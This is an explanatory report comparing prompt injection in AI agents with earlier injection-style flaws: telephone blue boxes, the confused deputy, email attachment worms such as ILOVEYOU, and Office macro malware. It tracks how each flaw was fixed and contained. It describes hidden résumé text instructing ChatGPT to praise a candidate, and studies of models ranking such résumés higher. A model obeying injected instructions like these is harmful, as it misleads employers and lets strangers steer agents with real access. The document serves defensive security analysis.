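# Prompt injection in AI agents and four earlier vulnerabilities tolerated for their usefulness: email attachments, Office macros, SQL injection and cross-site scripting

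## What an injection vulnerability is and how to tell when one has been contained

An injection vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets content from an untrusted source run as a command. Untrusted content is any text, file or page that someone other than the user or the operator could have written or altered, such as an incoming email, a comment on a website or a name typed into a form. Normally a program stores, displays or searches such content. If the program has the flaw, a stranger who words the content in the right way can make it do something else, using whatever access it has to files, money or messages.

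Prompt injection is the newest injection vulnerability. It affects software built on language models, especially AI agents, which can act on what they read. Companies sell agents, and people connect them to their email and documents, although nobody has removed the flaw. Something similar has happened at least four times before. Email attachments could run as programs. Office documents could contain macros, which are small programs. SQL injection let text typed into a website run as commands on its database, and cross-site scripting let a stranger's text run as a program in another visitor's browser. In each case, ordinary users stayed exposed for years while use of the software kept growing. If these cases are comparable to prompt injection, how they ended and how long that took is some of the best evidence of what may happen with it.

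### Commands and data on one channel

A command tells a machine what to do, and data is the material it works on. Problems arise when both arrive by the same path in the same form, because the machine then has only their content to tell them apart. *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), an essay from CERT.at, an Austrian computer emergency team, uses the hypothetical example of someone dictating the manual for a dictation program. The manual has to include the spoken phrase that deletes the last word, but when they say it, the software may delete a word instead of typing the phrase.

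Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, explains prompt injection using the telephone network, the best-known case in which outsiders exploited a shared channel. American long-distance exchanges signalled to each other with tones, on the same circuits that carried conversations. According to *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (Ritchie and Menard, 1978), one tone, switched on and off, showed the state of a line, and pairs drawn from six other tones encoded the number. John Draper, a telephone hobbyist, noticed that a plastic whistle from a cereal box produced the first tone, which had a frequency of 2,600 hertz.

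Others built a small tone generator known as a blue box, which Flory (1990) describes in *The great blue box phone frauds*. The caller dialled a free or cheap number and then sent a 2,600 hertz tone down the line. Equipment at the far end reacted as if the call had ended and waited for a new one. The caller's local exchange had received no signal that the call had ended, so it kept the caller connected to the long-distance network. The caller could then use tones to place a second call, and the billing equipment had no record of it.

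Nobody had to break into anything. The exchange obeyed tones, and it had no means of telling whose tones they were.

### The same flaw in a language model

A language model produces text by predicting what comes next from everything before it. Developers usually put their instructions and the material to be worked on into one block of text, the prompt. An AI agent is a language model that can also take actions through tools, such as sending email or running code. Prompt injection occurs when the model follows untrusted content as if it were an instruction, and the injection is indirect when that content arrives in material the model reads for its task. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) describes a harmless case, in which the British recruiter Louis Taylor found a line of white text at the bottom of a CV instructing ChatGPT to describe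 the candidate as exceptionally well qualified. The candidate did not get the job. Software that only ranks candidates can do little harm beyond ranking them badly, but an agent that reads the same CV and has access to the company's mailbox could do much more. Developers have no obvious way to give the agent its instructions through a separate channel, because current models do not firmly distinguish instructions from data, as David C (2025) argues for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

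### Structural fixes and partial fixes

AT&T's early answers to the tone problem were piecemeal. According to Schneier, the company sometimes changed the tones, made them more complicated or tried to keep them secret. Bell Laboratories also built equipment to detect fraudulent calls, and AT&T pressed for prosecutions. In *Fun with Dick and Jane*, an article from about 1978 in a Bell System magazine, Gum and Oxford reported that police arrested 160 people for using such boxes in 1976 and courts convicted 144 of them. They thought these countermeasures were well on their way to becoming effective deterrents. But Gum worked in AT&T's public relations, and the two also put provable losses from electronic fraud at a million dollars a year and wrote that the true total "may be many times greater".

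Such measures are partial fixes. A partial fix is a warning, filter or detector that makes an attack less likely to work, or riskier to try, but leaves the path open. Throughout the years of arrests, a caller with the right tones could still control the switch.

A structural fix changes the design or the default so that the content can no longer act as a command, whatever it contains. Telephone companies did this by moving the signals from the voice circuits to a separate data link between exchanges. Bell connected the first two offices this way, in Madison and Chicago, in May 1976, and the arrangement spread in the 1980s with a later standard, Signaling System 7. Dahlbom and Ryan (1978), in a companion article on the new system, describe "complete independence" between the customer's channel and the one that carried the signals. After the change, exchanges no longer acted on tones that a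 caller whistled into the handset.

The same two kinds of remedy exist for databases. A parameterised query is a database command whose structure the programmer fixes before adding any user input, so the database treats the input only as a value and the defence doesn't depend on recognising an attack. The partial remedy is a filter in front of the website that blocks input resembling an attack, which CERT.at calls "a band-aid or second line of defence". The filter fails if it doesn't recognise the attack.

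Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, conclude from SQL injection and cross-site scripting that "detection lost and structure won". That seems right about those two, but in both cases someone found a way to separate commands from data. Those fixes do not show that every injection vulnerability has a structural fix. Until something better is available, partial fixes may be all that limits losses.

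The telephone case also shows how long a structural fix can go without being widely adopted. Bell put separate signalling circuits on commercial trial in 1922 and used them between New York and Philadelphia into the 1940s, according to Dahlbom and Ryan's history. Flory reports that the company rejected the method for the wider network in the 1950s as too costly and difficult. Ritchie and Menard add that the tone system suited the electromechanical exchanges of the time and represented "a very large investment in existing plant". The case for separate signalling improved in the early 1960s, when engineers realised that electronic exchanges would take over and would need faster signalling to be worthwhile.

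Fraud was a small part of the reasoning. Ritchie and Menard list four limitations of the tones as slow speed, too few signals, susceptibility to interference, and cost. They mention fraud only briefly, under the third. The new system was expected to cut the wait on many long-distance calls from 10 or 20 seconds to about two, and it made new services possible. Narisetty and colleagues therefore treat the telephone story as an analogy, not as a claim about why engineers designed the later standard. Judging by Bell's own account, the fix for the blue box seems to have been largely a by-product of an upgrade the company wanted anyway.

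### The confused deputy

How much damage a misdirected program can do depends on what it has permission to do. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this problem its name and illustrates it with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write usage statistics to its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. The compiler let each user name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there, then let it overwrite the billing records.

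A confused deputy is a program that someone without its privileges has misled into using them on their behalf. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from both the user and its own licence, with no way to keep the two apart.

The attempted repairs divide in the same way as those for the telephone. A check for the billing file's name would have missed every other sensitive file in the directory, and a ban on the whole directory would have blocked people with a right to use it. Tymshare gave the compiler a way to state which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for their own file, and the compiler writes there without using its separate permission.

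At Tymshare, the user supplied a file name and the compiler treated it as a file name, so no text ran as code. Injection and the confused deputy are therefore different faults, but they make each other worse. Injection lets a stranger give the order, and the program's privileges determine what the order can achieve. A defender who cannot stop the order may still be able to reduce the program's privileges. David C recommends this approach to prompt injection, but warns that some risk will always remain because a language model is an "inherently confusable" deputy.

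### Five dates

This report compares cases using the same five dates for each, because a single date for when a problem was "solved" leaves out too much. For the telephone network, the five dates are as follows.

| Date | What counts | Telephone network |
|---|---|---|
| First public demonstration | Outsiders can learn how the attack works | Bell finds a blue box in 1961; *Esquire* describes the practice at length in 1971 |
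| First mass harm | Many victims or heavy losses, beyond isolated pranks | Toll theft grows in the early 1960s |
| Structural fix available | Someone can adopt a design that closes the path | Trial in 1922; in service on the modern network from 1976 |
| Structural fix on by default | Users get the protection without choosing it | During the 1980s; Bell planned for about 80% of long-distance trunks by 1985 |
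| Measured fall in harm | Someone has counted attacks or losses and found fewer | Blue boxes lose their use in the 1980s, but a loss figure for one year cannot show the fall |

Even these entries require judgement. The 1961 box was public only in the sense that its users knew about it. By 1971 there was a market. In the *Esquire* article, which Slate republished as *Secrets of the Little Blue Box* (2011), a seller recalls charging $1,500 a box and then negotiating a deal for a thousand at $300 each.

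The intervals between the dates matter more than the dates. The time from demonstration to mass harm is how much warning vendors had. The time from when a fix is available to when it becomes the default is the most revealing, because ignorance no longer explains the delay. If harm then takes longer to fall, it is usually because old equipment and software are still in use.

Measured harm is the hardest of the five to establish, as hidden text in résumés shows. The Star reports that the hiring platform Greenhouse estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick, while the staffing firm ManpowerGroup found hidden text in roughly 10% of those it scanned with AI. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real résumés and also arrived at about 1%. But more than 90%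 of the hidden passages contained no instructions, only extra material such as invisible lists of skills, a trick that predates language models. Counting only commands would lower the figure to roughly one résumé in a thousand. In the most recent year, the share of résumés with hidden text fell slightly while the number kept rising, so whether harm was growing depends on which measure is used.

An attack can also stop benefiting the attacker while the vulnerability remains. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language models rank ten invented applicants with identical experience. When one résumé contained an added line of praise or instruction, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved it up about four places on average. The gain shrank as more applicants used the line, and approached zero once about 80% of them did. The model was still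 just as vulnerable, but the applicants' advantages cancelled out. A fall in harm is evidence of containment only if something in the defences can explain it.

### Contained does not mean gone

A class of attack is contained when it stops being a common way to cause serious harm, even if single cases remain. A contained attack can still work, as one did on the telephone network. The last long-distance circuit in the continental United States to use the 2,600 hertz tone served Wawina, Minnesota, whose telephone company had fewer than 40 customers. The circuit closed on June 15, 2006, according to Telephone World's *Wawina, MN Telephone Sounds*, thirty years after Bell began moving signals to a separate channel. Enthusiasts were still sending tones down the line that year, and the tones still worked, but only for reaching other numbers on the same small exchange.

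The flaw had survived there, but it no longer mattered. A standard that required the removal of every vulnerable machine would have dated the end of the blue box to 2006, which would have badly misrepresented the risk. The looser standard depends on what counts as common and as serious, and software vendors have reason to set both thresholds high, so the fifth date should be based on a count rather than a vendor's assurance.

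### Wanted features and neglected mistakes

Software can stay exposed because the dangerous behaviour is a feature people want, or because it is a mistake that takes work to correct. CERT.at makes a similar distinction, classing SQL injection and cross-site scripting as programming errors, which programmers can avoid by writing the code correctly. It classes Office macros as a bad design decision. Microsoft meant documents to carry programs, so no advice to programmers could have removed the danger.

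Asking who would lose something if the structural fix were made may be a better way to tell a wanted feature from a neglected mistake than asking what the designer intended. Tone signalling was a deliberate design, and for decades the cheapest practical one, but callers other than blue box owners lost nothing they valued when it was replaced. The obstacle was the price of new equipment, so the case is closer to a neglected mistake. Cross-site scripting is harder to classify. Each vulnerable page contains an error, but the error is dangerous only because browsers run programs embedded in web pages, and few users would give that up.

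The same difficulty is more acute with prompt injection. Data can change what a language model does, which Schneier calls "a feature, not a bug." People buy agents largely to hand them a message or document and have them work out what needs doing.

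## Email attachments that run as programs

Email attachments became dangerous because people could send programs the same way they sent documents. When someone clicked on an attachment in the 1990s, the mail program passed the file to Windows, and the ending of the file's name determined how Windows opened it. Windows opened a text file in an editor, but it ran a program with all the rights of the person who had clicked, so the program could delete their files or send email in their name. Some of these programs were worms, which spread over a network by copying themselves. They mailed copies to everyone in the victim's address book, so each copy came from someone the recipient knew.

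### ILOVEYOU

The best-known of these worms appeared on May 4, 2000, as an email with the subject line ILOVEYOU and what looked like a love letter attached. According to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000), US Senate testimony from GAO, the audit office of Congress, when someone opened the attachment, the worm used Microsoft's email program, Outlook, to send itself to every entry in all of the victim's address books. It also overwrote files, including pictures, and tried to install a program that stole passwords.

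The attachment's full name was LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.vbs. The ending ".vbs" marked it as a program in VBScript, a simple language for automating tasks in Windows, but the University of Queensland (2000) warned the next day that computers did not always display this ending. Without it, the file appeared to be plain text. Microsoft introduced VBScript in 1996, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Axing VBScript in Favor of JavaScript/PowerShell* (2024). Nextgov's *How the 'love' virus works* (2000) reported that it came with Windows 2000, so people who had never written a script could run one by accident.

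The antivirus company Kaspersky notes that the ILOVEYOU worm exploited no vulnerability in Microsoft's products and used standard functions. Bishop (2000), in *Analysis of the ILOVEYOU Worm*, found no new technique in it and thought it could have done far more damage. Microsoft had designed Windows to run scripts and Outlook to let other programs read its address book and send mail through it.

By 6 p.m. on ILOVEYOU's first day, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University had received reports of more than 420,000 affected machines. By May 8 the count was over 500,000, at more than 650 sites, according to the center's advisory, CERT/CC (2000). According to GAO, ILOVEYOU spread faster than Melissa, a macro virus from the year before, because it struck during the working week and mailed itself to entire address books rather than just the first 50 names.

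Nobody knows what it cost. Early estimates ran from $100 million to over $10 billion worldwide, and GAO declined to choose among them because lost productivity is hard to price and companies rarely disclose their losses in full. News On 6 reported that a member of Congress cited an estimate of more than $15 billion from the insurance market Lloyd's of London. In Enterprise Systems Journal's *Microsoft Patches Outlook for Better or Worse* (2000), an analyst at the research firm Computer Economics gave a similar figure and said damage had grown by at least $1 billion a day. The highest estimate is about 150 times the lowest, so together they show little beyond that the cost was large.

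GAO's figures from individual agencies are more reliable. The Department of Labor spent over 2,800 staff and contractor hours on recovery. The Veterans Health Administration received seven million copies of the message but estimated that it spent about 240 hours on recovery. Parts of the Department of Health and Human Services had email disruptions lasting up to six days.

### Filters and warnings

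The first defences were partial fixes. Antivirus companies released updates within about a day, Bishop reports, but many filters checked for the original subject line, and copycats changed it. In one version, the attachment was disguised as an invoice for a Mother's Day present, supposedly charged to the recipient's credit card for about $300. The Defense Department counted at least 14 versions. According to GAO, some agencies' filters also discarded warnings about the worm because they contained its name.

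In June 1999, almost a year before ILOVEYOU, Microsoft released an earlier download (Microsoft, *Outlook E-mail Attachment Security Update*) that made users save an attached program to disk before running it (Poremsky, *Attachment Security Update*). The extra step served as a warning, but users could still run the program.

Steven Sinofsky, who ran Office at the time, later concluded that warnings like these achieve very little. In recollections quoted in The Register's *Ex-Microsoft Office chief reflects on early malware* (2020), he wrote that people in the middle of a task ignore them and that "no one reads text when there is an OK button right there." The evidence from 2000 is a little more favourable to user education. At the Commerce and Justice departments and one Treasury bureau, many infected messages arrived but few people opened the attachment, which GAO credits to awareness programmes.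 Justice estimated that its cleanup took only 98 hours. But GAO was repeating the agencies' own explanations and did not test them, and a worm that mails itself to whole address books can spread widely even if most recipients are careful.

Bishop's analysis explains why the problem was difficult in principle. A standard defence is to treat everything that arrives by email as data, and allow it to run only after a deliberate action by a trusted user. With ILOVEYOU, the trusted user took that action by double-clicking the attachment. Separating data from commands does not help much if the user who decides what may run can be tricked into running a malicious file.

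### The Outlook update

The structural fix took that decision away from the user. On May 15, 2000, eleven days after the outbreak, Microsoft (2000) announced what Sinofsky called "the unprecedented step of limiting certain popular functionality in Outlook". Microsoft released the update on June 8, according to its press statement (Microsoft, 2000), or June 7, according to its support article *OL98*.

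With the update installed, Outlook no longer let users open, save or print certain types of attachment. These included ordinary programs (.exe), VBScript and JavaScript files, and shortcuts (Bekker, *Microsoft Releases "Love Bug" Fix*, 2000). Enterprise Systems Journal counted more than 35 types. Microsoft defined the category as any type that "may have script or code associated with it". Outlook did not check whether a particular file was harmful, so attackers gained nothing by rewording the message or disguising the code. The files stayed in the mailbox and took up space (ITPro Today, *Outlook Tips and Techniques*, 2000), but the user could not see them. The block also applied to attachments people had received before installing the update (Karenware, 2000).

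The update guarded the address book less strictly. If another program tried to read the addresses or send mail, Outlook asked the user for permission, with "No" as the default answer. This was a partial fix that relied on the kind of dialog box Sinofsky later said people ignore, but it did limit what a worm could do after getting in by another route. The update also turned off most scripts inside messages.

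### What people lost

Complaints came quickly, and most concerned the guard on the address book. Handheld organisers no longer synchronised properly, and mail merge from Word failed. Bekker lists 13 software makers whose products the update affected, among them Novell, Palm and the maker of the BlackBerry. InternetNews' *Experts Applaud Microsoft’s Security Moves* adds business software from Siebel and SAP. Microsoft warned that the update could break software for disabled users, because it blocked a standard way for such software to press the Send button. Users could uninstall the update only by removing and reinstalling Office. The head of one public relations firm told Enterprise Systems Journal they were "not sure" they wanted the problem fixed.

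Karenware noted that the block on attachments would make it harder for software companies and support staff to send out programs and patches, and would stop animated greeting cards from working. But Sinofsky could point to other ways of sharing a program, such as a website or a shared network folder. People could still email documents and photographs, which made up most of their attachments. The block may have lasted mainly because relatively few people needed to email programs, and those who did had alternatives.

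Within a week of the complaints, Microsoft promised tools that would let administrators choose which attachment types to block and when warnings would appear. Only organisations that managed Outlook's security settings from a server could use these tools. Individual users could not unblock a type.

Microsoft had resisted this kind of change for some time. It first responded to the worms by denying fault and saying that customers had asked for the features attackers were using, according to a trade magazine quoted in Linux Today's *Microsoft patches up bruised Outlook*. A product manager said in Computerworld's *Microsoft Secures Outlook* that the company had worried security features would make the software much less appealing. Two outside experts told InternetNews that they had been waiting two years for Microsoft to act. Technical difficulty does not seem to explain the wait, since the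 fix was a download of about a megabyte and Microsoft had it ready about five weeks after the outbreak.

### From a download to a default

Outlook 2002, which went on sale in 2001, and Outlook 2003 had both the attachment block and the address-book guard on by default, according to Microsoft's *Taking Steps to Secure Outlook*. The list of blocked file types had grown to 71. Users of older versions still had to download the update or upgrade to get these protections.

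None of this protected people who used a different mail program. Sinofsky acknowledged in May 2000 that Outlook Express, the free program that came with Windows, was vulnerable too. In August 2004, Microsoft moved part of the protection into the operating system with Windows XP Service Pack 2, a free update. Outlook Express, the Internet Explorer browser and Microsoft's messaging software now shared one Windows component for handling risky files. When one of these programs saved a file from the internet, Windows attached a label, now called the Mark of the Web, recording where the file came from. If someone tried to run a labelled program, Windows warned them and asked whether to continue.

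For programs, this was again a partial fix, since the user could still approve running them. The label was more useful than an ordinary warning because it stayed with the file outside the mail program, so other software could apply stricter rules to it later. But the label could be lost, because some programs for unpacking archives did not copy it to the files inside, and some disk formats had nowhere to store it.

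### What attackers did next

The June 2000 Outlook update did not block .zip files, which are archives that can hold any other kind of file, because too many people used them for ordinary work. It only made users save them to disk before opening them. By early 2004, worms such as Mydoom and Bagle were spreading in zip archives. Some versions of Bagle locked the archive with a password and included the password in the message, so the recipient could open it but a virus scanner could not. The update did not block Word and Excel documents either, though they could carry macros.

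A list of dangerous attachment types also needs updating. Techzine's *Microsoft makes Outlook safer with more attachment blocking* reports that Microsoft was adding two more types in July 2025, and that attackers had been exploiting a Windows feature connected with one of them since June 2022. The block is structural, but it covers only the types on the list.

Other attackers stopped sending files. An email with a link has no attachment to block, and an email asking an accounts department to pay a supplier's invoice into a new bank account may need neither a link nor an attachment. Messages that trick people into giving away passwords, money or access are called phishing. In 2025 the FBI received 191,561 complaints of phishing or spoofing, more than for any other type of internet crime (Help Net Security, *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark*, 2026). The number has fallen from nearly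 300,000 in 2023, according to Strozniak's *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026), which puts the losses at $215 million.

That figure understates the harm from deceptive email because the FBI separately counts business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. It cost victims $3.05 billion in 2025, according to Security Point Break's *Fraud, Not Hacking, Drove 2025 Cyber Losses* (2026), about 14 times as much as the phishing category. Both figures cover only reported losses, and a stolen password may lead to a loss that the FBI records under another heading. No rule about file types could prevent most of these losses, because the criminals persuade a person and don't need to run a program.

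### The slow retirement of VBScript

Another structural fix available in May 2000 was to disable Windows Scripting Host, the part of Windows that runs VBScript files. CERT/CC pointed out in an advisory that ILOVEYOU needed Windows Scripting Host and that disabling it would stop the worm, but urged caution because users might lose functions they wanted.

More than 26 years later, VBScript is still on by default in Windows. Microsoft disabled it in the Internet Explorer 11 browser with updates for Windows 7 and 8 in August 2019 (*An update on disabling VBScript in Internet Explorer 11*, 2019). In 2023, it announced that it would remove the language from Windows. Microsoft (2025) set out three phases: VBScript first becomes an optional feature that is on by default, then is off by default from about 2026 or 2027, and is finally removed at a date not yet set. TechSpot's *Microsoft warns that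 killing VBScript could break Windows activation for businesses* (2026) reported in September that Windows was still in the first phase. Ebi Study's *VBScript廃止はいつ？* (2026), a Japanese guide for administrators published in October, expected the default to change around 2027.

Removing VBScript is taking longer than the weeks it took to block VBScript files in email, because blocking affected one route into the computer and removal affects everything built on the language since 1996. That includes Microsoft's own script for activating Windows on business computers, a replacement for which reached Windows 11 only in August 2026. Ebi Study warns that VBScript is also used inside installers and Excel macros, where a search for .vbs files will not find it, and that the things most likely to break are ones nobody knew were using it.

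### The five dates

| Date | Email attachments |
|---|---|
| First public demonstration | 1999 at the latest, when Microsoft issued an update against attached programs |
| First mass harm | May 2000, with ILOVEYOU (Melissa had overloaded mail servers in 1999, using a macro) |
| Structural fix available | June 2000, as an optional download for Outlook 98 and 2000 |
| Structural fix on by default | 2001, in Outlook 2002, for the listed file types only |
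| Measured fall in harm | No firm date; mass-mailing worms were still causing large outbreaks in 2004 and seem to have faded later in the decade |

The fix was first a download and became the default about a year later, far faster than on the telephone network, but people got the default only when they bought a new version of Outlook. The evidence is weakest for the last date, when attached programs stopped being a common cause of serious harm, because the FBI's complaint figures do not separate attachments from links. Outlook's block also does not explain all of the decline, because mail servers began to reject attached programs too, and many criminals moved to methods that made more money and attracted less attention than a worm.

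## Macros in Office documents

Outlook blocked attached programs but not Word and Excel files. According to *At last! Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* (Ducklin, 2022), people exchanged such documents hundreds or thousands of times more often than they exchanged programs, so blocking them would have made email much less useful. But an Office document can contain macros, which can do almost anything an ordinary program can. The protection therefore had to come from Office itself, and Microsoft took 27 years to make it the default.

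### What macros were for

Macros began as a way to avoid repetitive work. In *Throwback Thursday*, a series on macro viruses, Muttik (1999) explains that a user could record keystrokes and replay them, or write the commands in a macro language. The Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet already had such a language, but it could only reach files through the program's menus, so a user would have seen a virus's actions on the screen.

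Microsoft's macros were much more powerful. Arthur's *Following the wrong script* traces them to Bill Gates, who wanted Office to automate tasks as well as produce documents. A macro could format columns of figures or check the fields in a submitted form. A company could also attach one to Word's print command to stop staff from printing documents marked confidential.

Macros were dangerous because Office was designed to store them inside documents and to run some of them, chosen by the sender, as soon as anyone opened the file.

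A macro virus exploited both. When someone opened an infected document, the macro ran and copied itself into Word's shared template, a file of settings and shortcuts that Word loads every time it starts. It then copied itself into other documents the user worked on, which the user sent to colleagues and customers as part of their work. Unlike the ILOVEYOU attachment, an infected document was usually a real one that the recipient needed to read.

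### Concept, the "prank macro"

According to O'Reilly's *Macro Viruses*, two antivirus researchers had discussed the possibility of macro viruses in the 1980s, and a third wrote a paper about it in 1989. In December 1994 the researcher Joel McNamara wrote two working examples, one for Word and one for Excel, to demonstrate the risk.

The first macro virus to spread among the public appeared the following summer. Wells, in *Concept*, dates the first description he saw to August 9, 1995. The virus did little beyond copying itself and interfering with how people saved documents. The part of the code that would normally do damage held only a comment, "That's enough to prove my point."

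Microsoft avoided the word "virus" and called Concept a "prank macro", Ducklin recalls in *That didn't last!* (2022). The company had some grounds for playing it down, since it said in September 1995 that fewer than 0.5% of the Word users who called for help were reporting problems with Concept, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95*. But a Microsoft product manager told the same newspaper that Concept was "a wake-up call", and the company had accidentally sent out the virus itself on a CD-ROM for hardware manufacturers.

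Wells concluded from the available data that Concept had become the most common virus in the world within a year. Antivirus companies were slow to catch up because they had assumed that viruses did not infect data files, and because Word's file format was complicated and partly undocumented. In July 1996, eight of the 24 scanners that the magazine Virus Bulletin tested still missed Concept on their normal settings. Wells noted that no other macro virus had yet become common and declined to predict whether one would.

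By September 1999 there were about 5,000 macro viruses. Macro languages were easy to learn, so virus writers no longer needed specialist skills. Some new viruses had no author. Muttik found that errors in the way Word 6 copied macros could damage a virus without stopping it from spreading. Almost all of the roughly 200 variants of the Npad virus arose this way.

### Melissa

Concept had depended on people to share infected documents, but Melissa emailed them itself. On March 26, 1999, David L. Smith of New Jersey posted a Word document to an internet discussion group, claiming it contained passwords for adult websites. When someone opened it, the macro infected Word's template, lowered the program's macro security settings and used Outlook to mail the document to the first 50 entries in the address book.

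Melissa did not normally delete files, but it sent so much mail that it overloaded servers at more than 300 companies and government agencies. Microsoft suspended its outgoing email for about five hours. The FBI estimated that Melissa disrupted about one million email accounts and cost $80 million to clean up. Trend Micro's *20 Years of Macro Malware* puts the share of the world's computers infected at more than 20%, which would have meant tens of millions of machines. That is hard to believe, since the CERT Coordination Center estimated three days after the release that at least 100,000 machines were infected.

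### Warnings, signatures and new file types

Word already displayed a warning about macros when Melissa arrived. Microsoft had added it to an updated version of Word 95 and then to Office 97, where users saw a message that some macros "may contain viruses that could harm your computer." They could open the document without its macros (the default), open it with them, or leave it closed.

Dormann (2016), in *Who Needs to Exploit Vulnerabilities When You Have Macros?*, compared the warnings in successive versions of Office for the CERT Coordination Center and thought this one "pretty clear", but Melissa spread anyway. Users could turn the warning off permanently. It also gave no indication of what a macro would do, which made the choice difficult when the document came from someone they knew. And if a cautious user disabled macros, a legitimate document that depended on them would stop working,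 as Microsoft's *Protecting Office Documents from Macro Viruses* concedes.

Office 2000 let developers attach digital signatures to macros, so that Office could check who had published a macro and run only those from publishers the user trusted. It also changed the warning so that clicking OK opened the document with its macros disabled. But a signature identifies the publisher and does not show that the macro is harmless. Dormann warned that attackers might obtain trusted signing keys. The system also relied on macro authors taking the trouble to sign their macros, and in 2022 companies were still sharing unsigned ones.

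Macro viruses nevertheless became rare in the early 2000s, and many security companies declared them all but extinct. They revived briefly in 2006, when Trend Micro recorded nearly 19,000 detections in April. Explanations for the decline differ. Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015) credits security improvements in Office, while Molyett, in *Macro Intruders Sneaking Past Office*, credits users who had learned to disable macros. Ducklin credits a less visible change that made it harder for a macro in the template to copy itself into clean documents. His explanation best fits later events, because the macros that eventually returned in large numbers no longer relied on copying themselves.

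In 2007 Microsoft introduced separate file types for Office documents with and without macros. An ordinary Word document now ended in .docx and could not hold macros, while one with macros needed a different extension. This was a structural fix for .docx files, but Office still opened older .doc files, which might or might not contain macros. Molyett later found attackers using the new formats to hide the presence of macros.

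Protected View followed in 2010. It opened documents from the internet in an isolated, read-only mode with macros disabled. People could read a document safely in that mode, but they could leave it at any time, and attackers wrote messages in their documents asking them to do so.

Office 2010 made it easier to enable macros. In Office 2007, users had to open a window that explained the risk and select an option there. Office 2010 replaced this with a yellow bar and one obvious button, "Enable Content". Dormann assumed that Microsoft wanted to simplify the choice, but called the result "a step backwards" for security. Users could still read an explanation of the risk by clicking the words "Macros have been disabled", but Dormann discovered this only when he had almost finished writing an article on the subject.

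### The return of macro malware

By 2014 criminals had worked out that they could email a document containing a macro to large numbers of people and persuade some of them to click that button, so they no longer needed a virus that spread from one document to the next. The documents often included a plausible reason for enabling macros and an arrow pointing to the button. Once enabled, the macro usually downloaded the program that did the damage.

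Virus Bulletin's *Macro malware on the rise again* (2014) reported a small revival of macro malware earlier that year, limited to targeted attacks, before "things suddenly changed". The security company Websense counted about three million email attachments with macros in December 2014, according to ITPro's *IT security goes back to the future with macro malware* (2015), though some of them may have been harmless.

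eWeek's *Document Macro Malware on the Rebound* notes, citing a Sophos report, that every version of Office since 2007 had required users to allow macros before they ran. This default was therefore safe only if the user made the right decision every time. The approval prompts that some AI agents now show before they act have the same weakness.

Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection*, posted on March 22, 2016, reported that 98% of the threats aimed at Office used macros. The figure came from a service that screened email for business customers, and it counted detections, whether or not an infection followed. It does not measure how common attacks on Office were, but it does show that attackers rarely looked for programming errors in Office, since a macro worked on almost any version and needed only a click.

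### A block for those who asked

The same post announced that administrators could now block macros in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files from the internet. Users who left Protected View would have no button to enable them, but an organization's own macros would keep working. Office identified files from the internet by their Mark of the Web, a label Windows had been attaching since 2004. Microsoft extended the option to Office 2013 in September 2016.

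The block was off unless an administrator turned it on. *Increased Risks from Macro-Based Malware* (2016), published in June by the US government's CISA, pointed organisations to Dormann's article, which urged them to disable macros wherever they could. Dormann argued that if ten finance employees in an organisation of 10,000 need macros, it makes no sense to let the other 9,990 run them.

Large organisations had staff who could follow this advice, but most home users and small businesses did not. Ducklin (2022) notes in *Office macro security* that users without an administrator had to find the setting in Windows' policy editor or change the system registry by hand.

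Microsoft had a commercial reason for leaving macros on. Ducklin, who worked for Sophos, recalls that the security industry asked Microsoft for years to ship Office with macros off or to let customers leave them out, and that Microsoft always refused. It argued that reviewers and customers judge software by what it does when they first install it. If macros were off, people would conclude that Office didn't have them, and competitors would benefit. Ducklin found this annoying but understandable. By his account, most users didn't need macros but were exposed to the risk because the feature mattered to a smaller number of more influential customers.

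### On, off and on again

In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would make the block the default. From April, users who opened a document from the internet would see a red notice that Microsoft had blocked its macros, with a button to learn more but none to enable them. The change applied only to the Windows versions of Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Access and Visio.

Microsoft began testing the change with preview users on April 12. On July 6 a user, Vince Hardwick, asked in the comments under Microsoft's announcement whether the company had undone it. Angela Robertson of Microsoft replied that a rollback had started "based on feedback received" and apologised that it had begun before any announcement. Microsoft sent administrators a formal notice the next day. No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022), written by a developer who works with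 macros, reproduces the exchange between Hardwick and Robertson.

Microsoft did not say what the feedback was (The Hacker News, 2022). Ducklin attributes it to the many organisations that kept shared documents on cloud services, including Microsoft's SharePoint and OneDrive, and treated them as internal. Office treated some of these files as coming from the internet and blocked their macros. Organisations could avoid this by marking the services as trusted, but many had not. No Longer Set considered the policy sound and macros a serious threat, but described users' reaction as "a collective rage".

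Security experts were angry about the reversal too. On July 20 Microsoft told administrators that it was resuming the change. In the notice, which it had been updating since February, the only improvement Microsoft (2022) mentions making in the meantime is clearer instructions for users and administrators, including what to do about files on SharePoint. The block itself seems to have stayed the same, so much of the disruption may have come from poor preparation.

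According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, the block began reaching most subscribers on July 27, 2022, and business customers on the slowest update schedule in January 2023. Project, a planning program in the same family, did not get it until August 2024.

Macros still run despite the block if the file is in a folder the user or administrator has marked as trusted, if a trusted publisher has signed them, or if the user had enabled them in that document before the change. Otherwise, a user can unblock them by ticking a box in the file's properties in Windows, which removes the Mark of the Web.

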